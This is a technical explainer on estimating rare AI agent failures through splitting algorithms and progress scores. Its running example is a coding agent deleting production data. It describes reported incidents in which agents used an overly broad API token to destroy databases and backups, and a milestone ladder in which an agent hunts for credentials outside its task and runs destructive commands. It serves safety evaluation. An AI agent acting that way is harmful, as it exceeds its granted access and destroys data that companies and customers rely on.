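# Progress scores for estimating rare AI agent failures by splitting

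## How splitting estimates rare agent failures

Splitting uses simulation to estimate the probability of a rare event. The evaluator pauses simulation runs partway, copies the ones that seem to be heading toward the event, and continues from the copies, instead of repeatedly starting from the beginning and waiting for the event to occur. The evaluator then corrects for the copying to convert the final count of events into a probability.

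Splitting suits AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the results. Some of the agent failures that worry developers most are too rare to appear in a normal test. A trajectory is one complete run of an agent, including its outputs, its tool calls and its environment's responses. A prefix is a trajectory up to some intermediate point. To decide which prefixes to copy, the evaluator needs a progress score, which is a number for each prefix that should rise as failure becomes more likely. A level is a threshold on that score at which the algorithm selects trajectories and copies them.

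### Why ordinary sampling struggles

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to run the agent many times and report the fraction of trajectories that fail. If the probability is one in a million, a million trajectories yield one failure on average. But about 37 percent of such evaluations would contain no failures and give an estimate of zero, while about 26 percent would contain two or more and give an estimate at least double the true value. Reducing the relative error to 10 percent takes roughly 100 failures, and therefore 100 million trajectories. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule in *SCARCE* to an event with a probability of one in 100,000 and get ten million runs, which they consider prohibitive even for a single image classifier.

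Researchers sometimes draw enough samples to measure a rare failure directly, so that they can check their methods against the result. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,048,576 stories from a model of only 33 million parameters and found that one prompt led to a toxic story with probability 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which works out at 13 toxic stories. A coding agent needs far more compute per trajectory, since each one can involve many model calls and a whole software environment. Yet rates this low matter in deployment. Liu and colleagues cite a reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times daily.

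### A coding agent that deletes production data

Suppose a company's coding agent works in staging, a test copy of the live system. The failure is deleting production data, the live records that customers rely on, and its true probability is one in a million per trajectory. The agent has two failure routes, or distinct ways a trajectory can come to fail. On route A, the agent gets production access and then issues a destructive command. On route B, it writes a routine migration script (a program that changes a database's structure), the company's normal release process applies the script to the live system, and a side effect deletes the data.

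Route A resembles a real incident. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in staging when it ran into a problem with credentials. It then used an API token, a key to an online service, that had much broader permissions than its purpose required, and deleted the storage volume with a single call.

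The parallels for route B are looser. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database. The story is tagged "migration". SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that deleted ordinary files because it mishandled links between folders. Incidents like these show that a kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does.

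### The splitting identity

Splitting replaces one small probability with a product of larger ones. Let L₁ to L₅ be five increasing thresholds on the progress score and let L₆ be the failure itself. Then

P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₂) × P(L₄ | L₃) × P(L₅ | L₄) × P(L₆ | L₅).

Each factor after the first is the probability that a trajectory which has reached one level goes on to reach the next. If all six factors equal 0.1, their product is one in a million. A few hundred runs are enough to measure a probability of 0.1.

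The identity holds only if the levels are nested, so that a trajectory that reaches level 4 has also passed levels 1 to 3. In *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities*, Bréhier and Lelièvre (2019) ensure this by scoring each trajectory at the highest value it attains, so an agent that later backs off still counts as having reached the level. They also require every trajectory that ends in the target event to lie above the top threshold. An evaluator can meet this requirement by giving the top score to any trajectory that has failed. A trajectory on route B might then stay below level 1 until the data are gone, then pass all the levels at once.

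The factors must also be conditional, because testing each step separately and multiplying the results can give the wrong answer. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample. A hidden variable, fixed at the start of a run, determines whether the agent passes every step or none, and it is favourable in one run out of ten. From a fresh start, each step then succeeds with probability 0.1. Multiplying two steps gives 0.01, but the real probability of passing both is 0.1. Splitting avoids this error because each stage begins from prefixes that the earlier stages produced, which already include favourable runs in the right proportion.

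### One estimation run

An estimation run is one execution of the whole algorithm and yields one estimate. The table shows a run that starts 1,000 trajectories and makes ten copies at each level. The steps are from route A, and the counts are invented, with chance variation around 0.1.

| Level | What has happened | Continuations started | Reached the level | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks for a way around a credential error | 1,000 | 112 | 0.112 |
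| 2 | It searches for keys outside its task folder | 1,120 | 97 | 0.087 |
| 3 | It finds a key that works on production | 970 | 91 | 0.094 |
| 4 | It connects to production | 910 | 103 | 0.113 |
| 5 | It writes a command that would delete data | 1,030 | 88 | 0.085 |
| 6 | The data are gone | 880 | 95 | 0.108 |

The algorithm simulates the 1,000 trajectories and scores each prefix as it grows. Most trajectories finish the task without crossing the first threshold and count as misses. For the 112 that cross, the algorithm saves the prefix at the crossing, makes ten copies of it and lets the agent continue normally from each copy. Of these 1,120 continuations, 97 reach level 2. The algorithm saves and copies these in the same way and repeats the process at each later level. In the end, 95 continuations result in deleted data.

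Multiplying the six fractions gives 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The intermediate counts cancel, leaving the 95 failures divided by 1,000 × 10⁵, where 1,000 is the starting number and 10⁵ accounts for the copying at five levels. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) analyses this estimator. The run took 5,910 stretches of simulation, most shorter than a full trajectory.

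How precise is the result? In the simplest case, where all prefixes at a level have the same chance of ending in failure, Lagnoux and Lezaud give the variance of the estimate relative to the squared probability as

Σ (1/rₖ) × (1/γₖ₊₁ − 1/γₖ), for k = 0 to 5,

where γₖ is the probability of reaching level k (with γ₀ = 1) and rₖ is the starting number times all the copies made up to level k. With 1,000 starts, tenfold copying and factors of 0.1, each term is 0.009. The sum is 0.054, a relative standard error of about 23 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million trajectories to match it. That is the favourable case. If some prefixes at a level are close to disaster and others are harmless, a further term enters the variance, and it disappears only when the score groups prefixes by their eventual-failure probability, the chance that a prefix ends in failure if the agent continues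 normally.

The number of copies determines whether the population shrinks or grows from level to level. With factors of 0.1, making five copies instead of ten would halve the population at every level and leave about 31 continuations for the last stage. Making twenty would double it at every level, to 32,000. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* derives the rule that the expected number of paths reaching each threshold should stay roughly constant. Lagnoux and Lezaud likewise recommend using the same probability at every level and setting the number of copies to its inverse.

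Copying an agent's prefix means copying the text and also restoring the test environment's files, databases and open sessions as they were at the saved moment. Otherwise, the continuations start from a different state than the one the agent had reached. The copies must also be able to diverge. If the model always picks its most probable next token and the environment is deterministic, every copy produces the same continuation.

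### Fixed levels, adaptive levels and weighted ensembles

The run above used fixed levels, which the evaluator chooses in advance using a reasonable guess at how hard each step is. If the probability of connecting to production given level 3 were only 0.001, a thousand continuations would produce one success on average, and more than a third of runs would produce no successes at that step and return an estimate of zero.

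Adaptive splitting sets the thresholds from the observed scores, so they don't have to be guessed in advance. The algorithm that Bréhier and Lelièvre describe first runs a fixed number n of trajectories to the end. It then discards the one with the lowest score, picks a survivor at random, copies it up to the point where it first exceeded the discarded score, and simulates a new ending from there. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n. Once every trajectory has passed the top threshold, the algorithm multiplies the estimate by the fraction of trajectories that fail. With 1,000 trajectories, reaching an estimate of one in a million takes about 13,800 replacements. Ties are likely for agents, because their scores are often whole numbers. When trajectories tie for the lowest score, the algorithm discards them all at once and adjusts the factor accordingly. If every trajectory has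 the same score, no survivor is left to copy and the algorithm stops.

A coarser version discards 90 percent of the population at once by setting the next level at the score that the top tenth exceeds. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, set their levels at such a quantile. If each completed level keeps a fraction p₀ of the samples, their estimate is p₀ raised to the number of completed levels, times the fraction of the last population that meets the target. Five levels at 0.1 and a final fraction of 0.1 again give an estimate of one in a million. In their problem only the prompt is random, because the model they test answers each prompt deterministically. To spread the copies out, they make small random changes to the numbers that generate a prompt and keep a change only if the response stays beyond the current level. This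 variant, called subset simulation, works on complete inputs, whereas an agent evaluation can copy a prefix and sample a new continuation.

Weighted ensemble sampling uses bins instead of a ladder of thresholds. Liu and colleagues keep a constant number of prefixes, whose weights sum to one. At set checkpoints, the algorithm sorts the prefixes into bins, decides how many each occupied bin should hold, and draws that many from the bin's current members in proportion to their weights. The children share the bin's total weight equally.

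Suppose 990 of 1,000 coding-agent prefixes look ordinary at the first checkpoint and 10 involve a production key. These two bins carry total weights of 0.99 and 0.01. An equal split assigns 500 prefixes to each bin, so each ordinary prefix now weighs 0.00198 and each prefix with a key weighs 0.00002. The final estimate is the sum of the weights of all trajectories that fail. If five of the 500 prefixes with a key go on to delete the data, they add 5 × 0.00002 = 0.0001 to the estimate.

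Half the computation now goes to prefixes that hold one percent of the probability, and the total probability is unchanged. Every occupied bin keeps at least one prefix, so ordinary-looking prefixes stay in the run in smaller numbers and with larger weights. The bins do not need to be ordered, so an evaluator can group prefixes by similarity without ranking them.

### The failure test and the progress score

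The failure test is the rule for deciding whether a finished trajectory counts as a failure. For the coding agent, it could compare the production database before and after the run and flag any unauthorised loss of records. This rule defines the probability that the evaluator is estimating, so changing the rule changes that probability. The progress score only directs computation. Using a different score doesn't change the true probability or the average of the estimates over endlessly many runs, though it can enormously change the spread of individual estimates.

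In the running example, a comparison of databases detects deletions by either route, but a score that counts steps toward production access rises steadily on route A and barely changes on route B, where the agent is doing its assigned task.

This was less of a concern in older applications, because one measurement could often serve both purposes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two aircraft that must not be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. A common guide in searches for collisions is the miss distance at the point of closest approach, which is nearly the same quantity. Some language-model failures are similar. Eshra and colleagues study responses that run on far too long, and the number of generated tokens both defines the event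 and sets the levels.

A database is either deleted or not. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers almost exactly this case, in which an agent's combination of tool calls deletes important data, and observes that a yes-or-no test gives a search no guidance until the event has occurred. The paper's method is importance sampling, which alters the model to make failures common and reweights the results. Like splitting, it needs a signal to guide the search that is separate from the definition of the event.

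Keeping the two separate lets the evaluator change the failure test after the run. Liu and colleagues generated stories with one toxicity threshold in mind, then lowered the threshold and applied it to the same weighted samples. At the lowest threshold, their weighted ensemble estimates differed from the reference value by 1.2 to 14.1 percent. Two methods that steer generation toward the original event were off by about 60 percent.

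Wang and colleagues, who study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), instead estimate the probability that the score itself exceeds a threshold. They then multiply this by the score's precision (the share of high-scoring cases that are true failures) and divide by its recall (the share of true failures that score high). The estimate therefore depends on the score, and the correction is only as good as the labelled failures it relies on. If those labels omit a route to failure, the recall looks higher than it is.

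### Origins

Splitting goes back to early Monte Carlo work in physics. Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, applied sampling to radiation passing through shields, and *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) credits a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris with introducing splitting. Adaptive versions followed in the 2000s under several names, as *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) recounts. The methods reached language-model evaluation in 2026, through work by the Wang, Eshra and Liu groups and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which also uses adaptive levels. The three groups' experiments concern jailbreaks, runaway responses and toxic stories, so there is still little evidence on agents that use tools.

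## What an ideal progress score measures

The 23 percent error in the worked run depends on the assumption that every prefix at a level had the same chance of ending in failure. A progress score that measured this chance directly would make that assumption true. Nobody can compute such a score for a real agent, but it is the standard for judging the scores evaluators build.

### The eventual-failure probability

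Let h(x) be the probability that a trajectory beginning with the prefix x eventually fails. Liu and colleagues call h the prefix value function, and physicists call it the committor. Before the agent has done anything, h is the failure probability the evaluator wants to estimate. Once the trajectory has finished, h is 1 if the failure test flags it and 0 otherwise.

A recursion connects each prefix to its possible successors:

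h(x) = Σₐ P(a | x) Σₒ P(o | x, a) h(x, a, o).

Here P(a | x) is the probability that the agent's next action is a, and P(o | x, a) is the probability that the environment then responds with o. Yang and colleagues write the same recursion for plain text, as a sum over next tokens. In both versions, the value of h at the current step is the average of its values at the next step.

In this example, each of route A's six steps has a probability of 0.1, and we ignore route B. An agent that has found a working production key has three steps to go, so h is 0.1³, or 0.001. h rises to 0.01 if the agent connects to production and falls to about zero if it returns to its task. The average of h after this step is therefore about 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, the same as before the step.

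### Why it is the ideal score

Splitting adds error of its own when it copies one prefix and drops another. If the two have the same h, exchanging them leaves the expected number of failures unchanged. Liu and colleagues turn this into an exact formula for weighted ensembles. Part of the variance comes from propagation, meaning the random choices that move h up or down between checkpoints. The rest comes from resampling, the random choice of which prefixes to keep and copy. A bin's contribution to the resampling variance is

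(W² / n) × V,

where W is the bin's total weight, n is the number of children it receives, and V is the variance of h among its prefixes. If every bin contains prefixes with a single value of h, V is zero and resampling adds nothing. For adaptive splitting, *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) reports the matching result: of all scores, the committor gives the lowest variance.

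A threshold algorithm only compares scores, so any strictly increasing transform of h works equally well. For example, h, its square and its logarithm all put prefixes in the same order and lead to the same adaptive run. If the levels are fixed, the evaluator must transform the thresholds too. The score must rank prefixes correctly across steps as well as within each step. A score that ranks them correctly at each step but also rises as the transcript gets longer would rank long, harmless trajectories above short, dangerous ones.

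Weighted ensembles require even less of a score, because they only compare prefixes at the same checkpoint. Liu and colleagues point out that a score can be useful even when its values are far from h, as long as it separates prefixes with different futures.

Grouping by h does not determine how many copies each group should get. In the large-sample formula of Liu and colleagues, each bin at each checkpoint contributes π²(U + V)/α, where π is the bin's probability, α is its share of the copies, and U is the average variance that the next stretch of simulation adds to h. The total is smallest when α is proportional to π√(U + V). If two equally probable bins both have h = 0.01, but the outcome in one depends on the next action and the outcome in the other depends on something much later, the first bin should get most of the copies now.

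### What the score has to take into account

Most of the mathematics assumes a Markov process, one whose future depends only on its present state. An agent is Markov only if the state includes the transcript, files, databases, open sessions, pending jobs and anything else that can affect what happens next. On route B, two trajectories might have identical recent messages while only one has a harmful migration script waiting in the release queue. Their values of h would be very different, but a score based only on the latest action would be the same for both.

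A milestone label also leaves out part of the agent's state. The label "connected to production" might apply both to an agent that connected with read-only access for a report it was asked to write and to one that connected after working around a credential error. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, who estimate agent risk from prepared milestone states, warn that their method can fail when those states differ from the ones agents reach in deployment.

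The value of h also depends on how much time is left. Suppose an agent connected to production has a 0.1 percent chance of issuing a destructive command at each remaining step. Then h is 4.9 percent with 50 steps left and 0.2 percent with two. *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms* (2017) adapts splitting to trajectories of fixed duration and finds that the score must in general depend on time as well as state.

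A score that ignores time can make a splitting run return an estimate of zero. Bréhier and Lelièvre consider events that depend on where a process is at the end, and a simple score that depends only on where it is now. Every trajectory may pass the top threshold and then fall back, so that none counts as an event. The same problem could arise for a coding agent if the failure test inspected the database after the run but the score counted the records missing at each moment. An agent that deleted a table and then restored it from a backup would get the top score, but the test would find no failure. Bréhier and Lelièvre instead use a time-dependent score that reaches its maximum only if the event occurs at the end.

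### The best precision splitting can reach

If the score were h and every trajectory crossed each level exactly, all the prefixes at a level would be equally dangerous. With N continuations per level, the variance formula for the worked run then reduces to

(1/N) × Σ (1 − pₖ)/pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of getting from one level to the next. Six levels of 0.1 and N = 1,000 give the same 23 percent error as before. With steps of equal probability, as *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* notes, the relative variance approaches |ln p|/N as the number of levels grows. For one in a million this is 0.0138, an error of 12 percent.

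| Levels | Probability of each step | Relative error, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 54% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 23% |
| 12 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 13% |
| Limit of many levels | close to 1 | 12% |

Adaptive splitting that replaces one trajectory at a time reaches this limit. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) cites the result that in the ideal case the number of replacements follows a Poisson distribution with mean N|ln p|. In the earlier example with 13,800 replacements, the standard deviation is about 118. Each replacement lowers the estimate by 0.1 percent, so a difference of 118 replacements changes it by about 12 percent.

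The adaptive run uses about 14,800 stretches of simulation, against 6,000 for the six fixed levels, so its gain is smaller than it looks. Getting to 12 percent with six levels would take about 3,900 continuations per level, or 23,500 in total, so the adaptive run needs a little over a third fewer stretches. The comparison is rough because the stretches differ in length.

When N is large, choosing the levels during the run gives the same variance as fixing them optimally in advance, as Cérou and Guyader (2014) prove in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*. They suggest keeping about three quarters of the population at each round, which corresponds to the 48-level row. But they assume the score is already chosen, and if it is poor, even optimal levels can group very different prefixes together.

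### The cost of mixing unlike prefixes

Suppose 1 percent of the prefixes that enter a level have a 0.1 probability of failing and the rest never fail. The average h is then 0.001. If 100 prefixes enter, the chance that none of them can fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

Making more copies of each entrant does not fix this. Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 copies of each, for 100,000 continuations in all. If every entrant had h = 0.001, there would be about 100 failures, and the relative error would be 10 percent. With the mixed population, 37 percent of runs produce no failures because every copy descends from a harmless prefix. Another 37 percent include exactly one dangerous entrant and give roughly the right answer. The remaining 26 percent include two or more and give at least about double the right answer. The estimates vary as much as they would under ordinary sampling with one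 expected failure.

Either more entrants or a score that separates the dangerous ones would reduce this part of the error. Reducing it to 10 percent would take about 10,000 entrants. A run with no dangerous entrants contains no sign that any were missing, which is one reason the variance estimated from a run can be misleading.

In the same population, the variance V is 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001², which is 99 times the square of the average h. If weighted ensemble draws 500 children from a bin with this population, the draw alone adds a relative error of 44 percent to the bin's contribution. Putting the dangerous prefixes in their own bin removes that error.

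As a control, Liu and colleagues assigned prefixes to bins at random on their rare toxic-story prompt, so the bins were unrelated to h. Copying based on these bins was worse than not copying at all, with an estimated sample efficiency 0.18 times that of ordinary sampling. About 91 percent of the estimates were zero, but a few large ones kept the average within a factor of two of the reference value.

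### The circularity

Evaluators can't simply compute h. As Yang and colleagues observe, its value before the first token is the very probability that the evaluator set out to estimate. The recursion offers no shortcut, because it sums over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens. Learning h from ordinary trajectories runs into the original problem again. At a failure probability of one in a million, a training set would contain one failure per million trajectories. (Learned value functions, which a later section covers, have to get around this shortage.)

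Physicists face the same difficulty. Rolland and Simonnet note that computing the committor directly works only for systems with up to about three dimensions, where splitting is less appealing anyway.

The method is still usable because it needs only a ranking, which contains much less information than h. An evaluator may be confident that an agent with a production key is more dangerous than one without, but not know whether the key makes failure a thousand or a hundred thousand times more likely. The ranking is enough to guide the copying, and the method estimates the probabilities from the run. The estimator is unbiased with any score, so errors in the ranking increase its variance but don't change its average.

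Studies in physics give mixed evidence on how much error in a score is tolerable. *A rare event algorithm links transitions in turbulent flows with activated nucleations* (2018) obtained rather good results with a score that it describes as a very rough approximation of the committor's level surfaces. Rolland and Simonnet studied much simpler systems, with only two degrees of freedom, and found conditions under which a non-optimal score pushed the variance far above the theoretical value. The excess disappeared when they used the committor. A rough score can therefore perform poorly even in a simple system. The behaviour of agents is far less well understood, so it seems unwise to assume that a rough score will work for them.

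### What a usable substitute needs

Yang and colleagues list three properties of a good search signal, which they call observability, alignment and recall. They intend the list for importance sampling, but it also applies to splitting with small changes.

The score must vary among trajectories that have not failed, unlike the failure test, which gives them all the same value. It should also rise with h over the whole length of a trajectory. The high-scoring region should include all the important ways to fail, even if it also includes harmless prefixes.

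Recall matters more than precision. If nine in ten high-scoring prefixes are harmless, the evaluator needs roughly ten times as many copies, which is a predictable increase in compute. If a dangerous prefix gets a low score, the algorithm rarely copies it, so most runs miss its contribution and a few overstate it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal based only on the delete command also flags attempts made without those permissions. They consider this acceptable because every real failure includes the command. A score based on production access can't be justified this way, because it misses route B.

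Splitting also requires the score to use only information available at the checkpoint. Liu and colleagues' proof of unbiasedness holds for any binning rule that meets this condition. A grader that reads finished trajectories and then rescores their earlier prefixes would violate it. The score must also take little compute, because the algorithm calculates it many times per trajectory.

### Placing the levels

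With h as the score, levels spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale give every step the same probability, provided h lands exactly on each level rather than jumping past it. A run whose prefix has h = a must reach any higher level b before it can fail, because failure means h = 1. If h lands exactly on b, then a equals the chance of reaching b times b, so that chance is a/b. For a starting value of one in a million, levels at 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 0.01 and 0.1 therefore give every step a probability of 0.1.

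Equal steps in a practical score are not necessarily equally hard. Going from two milestones to three may be a hundred times harder than going from one to two. Adaptive levels avoid this problem by setting each threshold based on the scores that runs actually reach.

Whole-number scores limit how much adaptation can help. If 890 of 1,000 trajectories tie at zero, the algorithm removes all 890 together, and the first factor is 0.11. A score with six milestones therefore behaves like six fixed levels, and its best possible error rises from 12 percent back to about 23 percent. Cérou and Guyader break ties by attaching a random number to each sample, but the resulting order among tied prefixes carries no information about h. A finer score improves precision only if its finer distinctions reflect differences in h.

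A run should restart from the first point at which a survivor exceeds the discarded score, even though in discrete time that point can be well above it. According to the study of turbulent flows, restarting anywhere else biases the computed transition times.

Jumps over several levels are more damaging than ties. Suppose an agent sometimes goes straight from ordinary work to a production connection because a configuration file it was given contains the key. If this has a probability of 0.0001, one step has replaced four steps with a probability of 0.1 each. Fewer than one in ten runs with 1,000 starts would include such a jump. When one occurs, tenfold copying at each of the four levels turns a single prefix into 10,000 identical starting points. The intermediate levels don't help on this path, but scoring more often may, for instance after the agent opens the file and before it uses the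 key.

### How much copying a score can support

*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) gives a criterion for when a score, which the paper calls an importance function, leads to a stable and efficient algorithm. The criterion belongs to large deviation theory, which studies how fast probabilities shrink as events become rarer. The paper considers a family of problems indexed by n, in which the failure probability shrinks roughly like e^(−nW). W is determined by the most probable path to the event, and is larger when that path is more improbable.

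Let G be the importance function multiplied by the logarithm of the average number of copies per split and divided by the gap between levels. In Dean and Dupuis's convention, G falls as the event gets closer and is at most zero once it occurs. Between state x and state y, splitting multiplies the population by about e^(n[G(x) − G(y)]). The probability of moving from x to y is about e^(−nJ), where J is larger for less likely moves. The expected population therefore doesn't grow exponentially if G(x) − G(y) is at most J for every pair of states. A function with this property is called a subsolution. Dean and Dupuis prove that the number of simulated copies grows more slowly than exponentially if and only if G is a subsolution.

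On any path the agent can take, the number of copies made at each level must not exceed one divided by the probability of reaching that level from the previous one. Suppose a legitimate task takes the coding agent through four levels, each reached with probability 0.5. Making ten copies at each level then multiplies the population by five every time, or by 625 in all, and nearly all of the copies are harmless. Methods with a constant population avoid this growth, but most of their copies can still end up doing the same harmless work.

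The variance depends on G at the starting point, because the average squared estimate from a single start shrinks like e^(−n[W + G]). With no copying, G is zero and the rate matches ordinary sampling. A subsolution can be at most W at the starting point, which gives e^(−2nW), the same rate as the squared probability. The relative error then no longer grows exponentially as the event gets rarer, and Dean and Dupuis call such a scheme asymptotically optimal. A smaller G is less efficient but remains stable, so a score that causes too little copying is safer than one that causes too much.

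The main attraction of the criterion is that subsolutions are often much easier to construct than the exact solution. But it requires a family of ever rarer problems and a way to calculate path costs, and an evaluator of a coding agent usually has neither. The evaluator can still heed the warning to check how often harmless trajectories reach high levels before choosing how many copies to make.

### Failures that come in a single action

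Sometimes even the ideal score doesn't help. An agent might do ordinary work until one particular step, where it issues a destructive command with a probability of one in a million. If nothing earlier makes the command more or less likely, every prefix before that step has the same h, one in a million, and h then jumps to 0 or 1 with no intermediate levels. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, V is zero in every bin and all the variance comes from propagation at a single step, so splitting is only as precise as ordinary sampling.

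Risk can rise gradually before a sudden action. In the PocketOS incident, the credential problem and the agent's use of a broad token came before the deletion, and an evaluator could have placed levels at both points.

Many failures probably combine gradual steps with one very unlikely action. Suppose three gradual steps, each with a probability of 0.1, lead to a final action with a probability of 0.001. If each gradual step gets 1,000 continuations and the final action gets about 100,000, the error is 10 percent for the final action and 19 percent overall. Ordinary sampling would need about 27 million full trajectories for the same overall precision. Splitting still saves a great deal of computation, but almost all of the computation that remains goes to the final action.

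An evaluator can also split between tokens within an action. The model may commit to a command gradually, over its written reasoning or the first half of the command, and splitting between tokens can then find levels that splitting between actions misses. If all the rarity lies in one token and the evaluator has access to the model's output probabilities, the evaluator can average that token's probability over the sampled prefixes instead of waiting for the token to appear.

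*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* defines the levels on the model's internal activations. It draws activation vectors at random and uses gradients to move them toward a region where a rare target token appears. Because the activations are continuous, the score can rise gradually even though the token is a single event. However, the randomness comes from the activations and not from an agent's choices, so the method estimates a different probability from the one in the coding-agent example.

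Importance sampling avoids the limit another way, by making the unlikely action itself more likely. Yang and colleagues report that it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included, on a set of events they call Token Presence, which had probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. Those tests used models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind current coding agents.

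## Milestones written by hand

The simplest substitute for h is a list of milestones, which are observable events that tend to come before the failure. The evaluator writes the list in advance and scores each prefix by the milestones it has passed. The method needs no training data or second model, but it covers only the failure routes the evaluator thought of.

### From a failure definition to a score

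Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2013), in *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*, show how to get milestones from the definition of the failure itself. Their field, statistical model checking, uses repeated simulation to estimate how often a system satisfies a formally stated property. They treat the failure as the last in a chain of properties, each of which implies the one before it:

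φₙ ⇒ φₙ₋₁ ⇒ … ⇒ φ₀.

Here φₙ is the failure, and φ₀ is true of every trajectory. Each property adds one condition to the previous one, so a trajectory satisfies φ₃ only if it has met conditions 1, 2 and 3. The score is the number of properties after φ₀ that the trajectory satisfies. The score must never fall as a prefix grows, and a trajectory must get the top score if and only if it fails.

Some failure definitions divide easily into milestones. If the failure is the loss of both a database and its backups, the loss of each is a separate condition. If it is the loss of 100,000 records, the evaluator can set levels at 100, 1,000 and 10,000. For an outage that must last an hour, the evaluator can set levels at ten minutes and half an hour.

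Other failures are single events with no obvious parts. For these, Jegourel and colleagues group the system's states into a few stages that must occur in order. Their example is the dining philosophers, a standard computer science problem in which 100 philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. The model has about 10⁹⁵ states, but for any one philosopher the paper groups them into six stages: thinking, trying to eat, holding one chopstick, holding two, eating, and putting the chopsticks down. The rare event is a given philosopher completing all six stages within seven steps. A philosopher must hold one chopstick before holding two, so every trajectory that reaches the event passes every milestone.

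The deletion of production data is harder to break into milestones. If records are missing, some process with permission to delete them must have done so. But the company's release process has this permission in every trajectory, so the condition doesn't distinguish between trajectories. To get more levels, the evaluator has to specify who deletes the data and how, and the resulting milestones are no longer necessary for the failure. Jegourel and colleagues call such a score heuristic, because it only correlates with the chance of failure. It still gives unbiased estimates if it meets the two requirements above and the splitting algorithm is unbiased.

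### A six-step ladder for the coding agent

The table turns route A into six milestones and gives the evidence for each. The "production" database is a replica inside the test environment.

| Score | Milestone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the deployment settings | The file log shows that the agent opened them |
| 2 | Finds production credentials | A working production key appears in a tool's output |
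| 3 | Connects to production | The database log shows a login from the agent's session |
| 4 | Gains write access | The session's permissions allow changes to records |
| 5 | Drafts a destructive command | A saved file or unsent command would delete records |
| 6 | Executes the command | A comparison of the database before and after shows an unauthorised loss |

The sixth row uses the failure test because a command can run without deleting anything, for instance if the database cancels the transaction. If running the command were enough for the top score, some trajectories would reach it without failing.

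This ladder describes only route A. On route B, the agent might earn one point by opening the deployment settings while it writes its migration script. The score then stays at 1 until the data disappear, when it jumps to 6. As a result, most estimation runs will produce estimates that are too low.

Trajectories on route A can also skip steps. With a token as broad as the one in the PocketOS incident, an agent would pass milestones 3 and 4 together. An agent might also start the test with an open session that has write access, so it never has to read the settings or find a key. The chain of properties, applied literally, gives this second agent a score of 0 because it hasn't met the first condition. A count of milestones passed gives 2, and the highest milestone reached gives 4. The last rule looks best here, since the danger comes from the access the agent now has, not from how it got that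 access.

### Unordered and alternative milestones

Many failures don't have a fixed sequence. An agent that destroys a database and its backups can start with either, and a ladder that puts the database first would give no credit to one that starts with the backups. Reliability engineers have long dealt with this using fault trees, which are diagrams of how the failures of parts combine into the failure of a whole system. Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019), in *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees*, turn such a tree into a splitting score automatically, with one rule for each kind of combination:

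- If the failure requires all the parts, the score adds up their scores.
- If any one part is enough, it takes the highest of them.
- If any k of m parts are enough, it adds up the k highest.
- If the parts must fail in a given order, a part that fails too early lowers the score.

The last rule would suit a failure defined as an unlogged deletion. An agent causes this failure if it switches off the audit log and then deletes records, but if it deletes the records first, the deletion appears in the log.

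The parts also need a common scale. In an example from Budde and colleagues, one part has a maximum score of 2 and another a maximum of 6, so a system halfway through gets 1 point in the first and 3 in the second. Dividing each score by its maximum removes the difference. Budde and colleagues report that, for a fixed computing time, these scores produced the narrowest confidence intervals on the most reliable versions of every system they tested. However, those systems were hardware designs with known components and failure rates, and someone had already drawn the tree. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) restates the rules and labels them time-agnostic because they ignore how much time remains.

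With these rules, an evaluator who knows about route B can add it to the score. Suppose route B has four milestones: the agent writes a migration script, the script contains a step that could delete records, the script passes review, and the release deletes the data. Either route is enough to cause the failure, so the score is the higher of the two fractions completed. An agent that has connected to production has completed 3/6 of route A, and one whose harmful script has passed review has completed 3/4 of route B.

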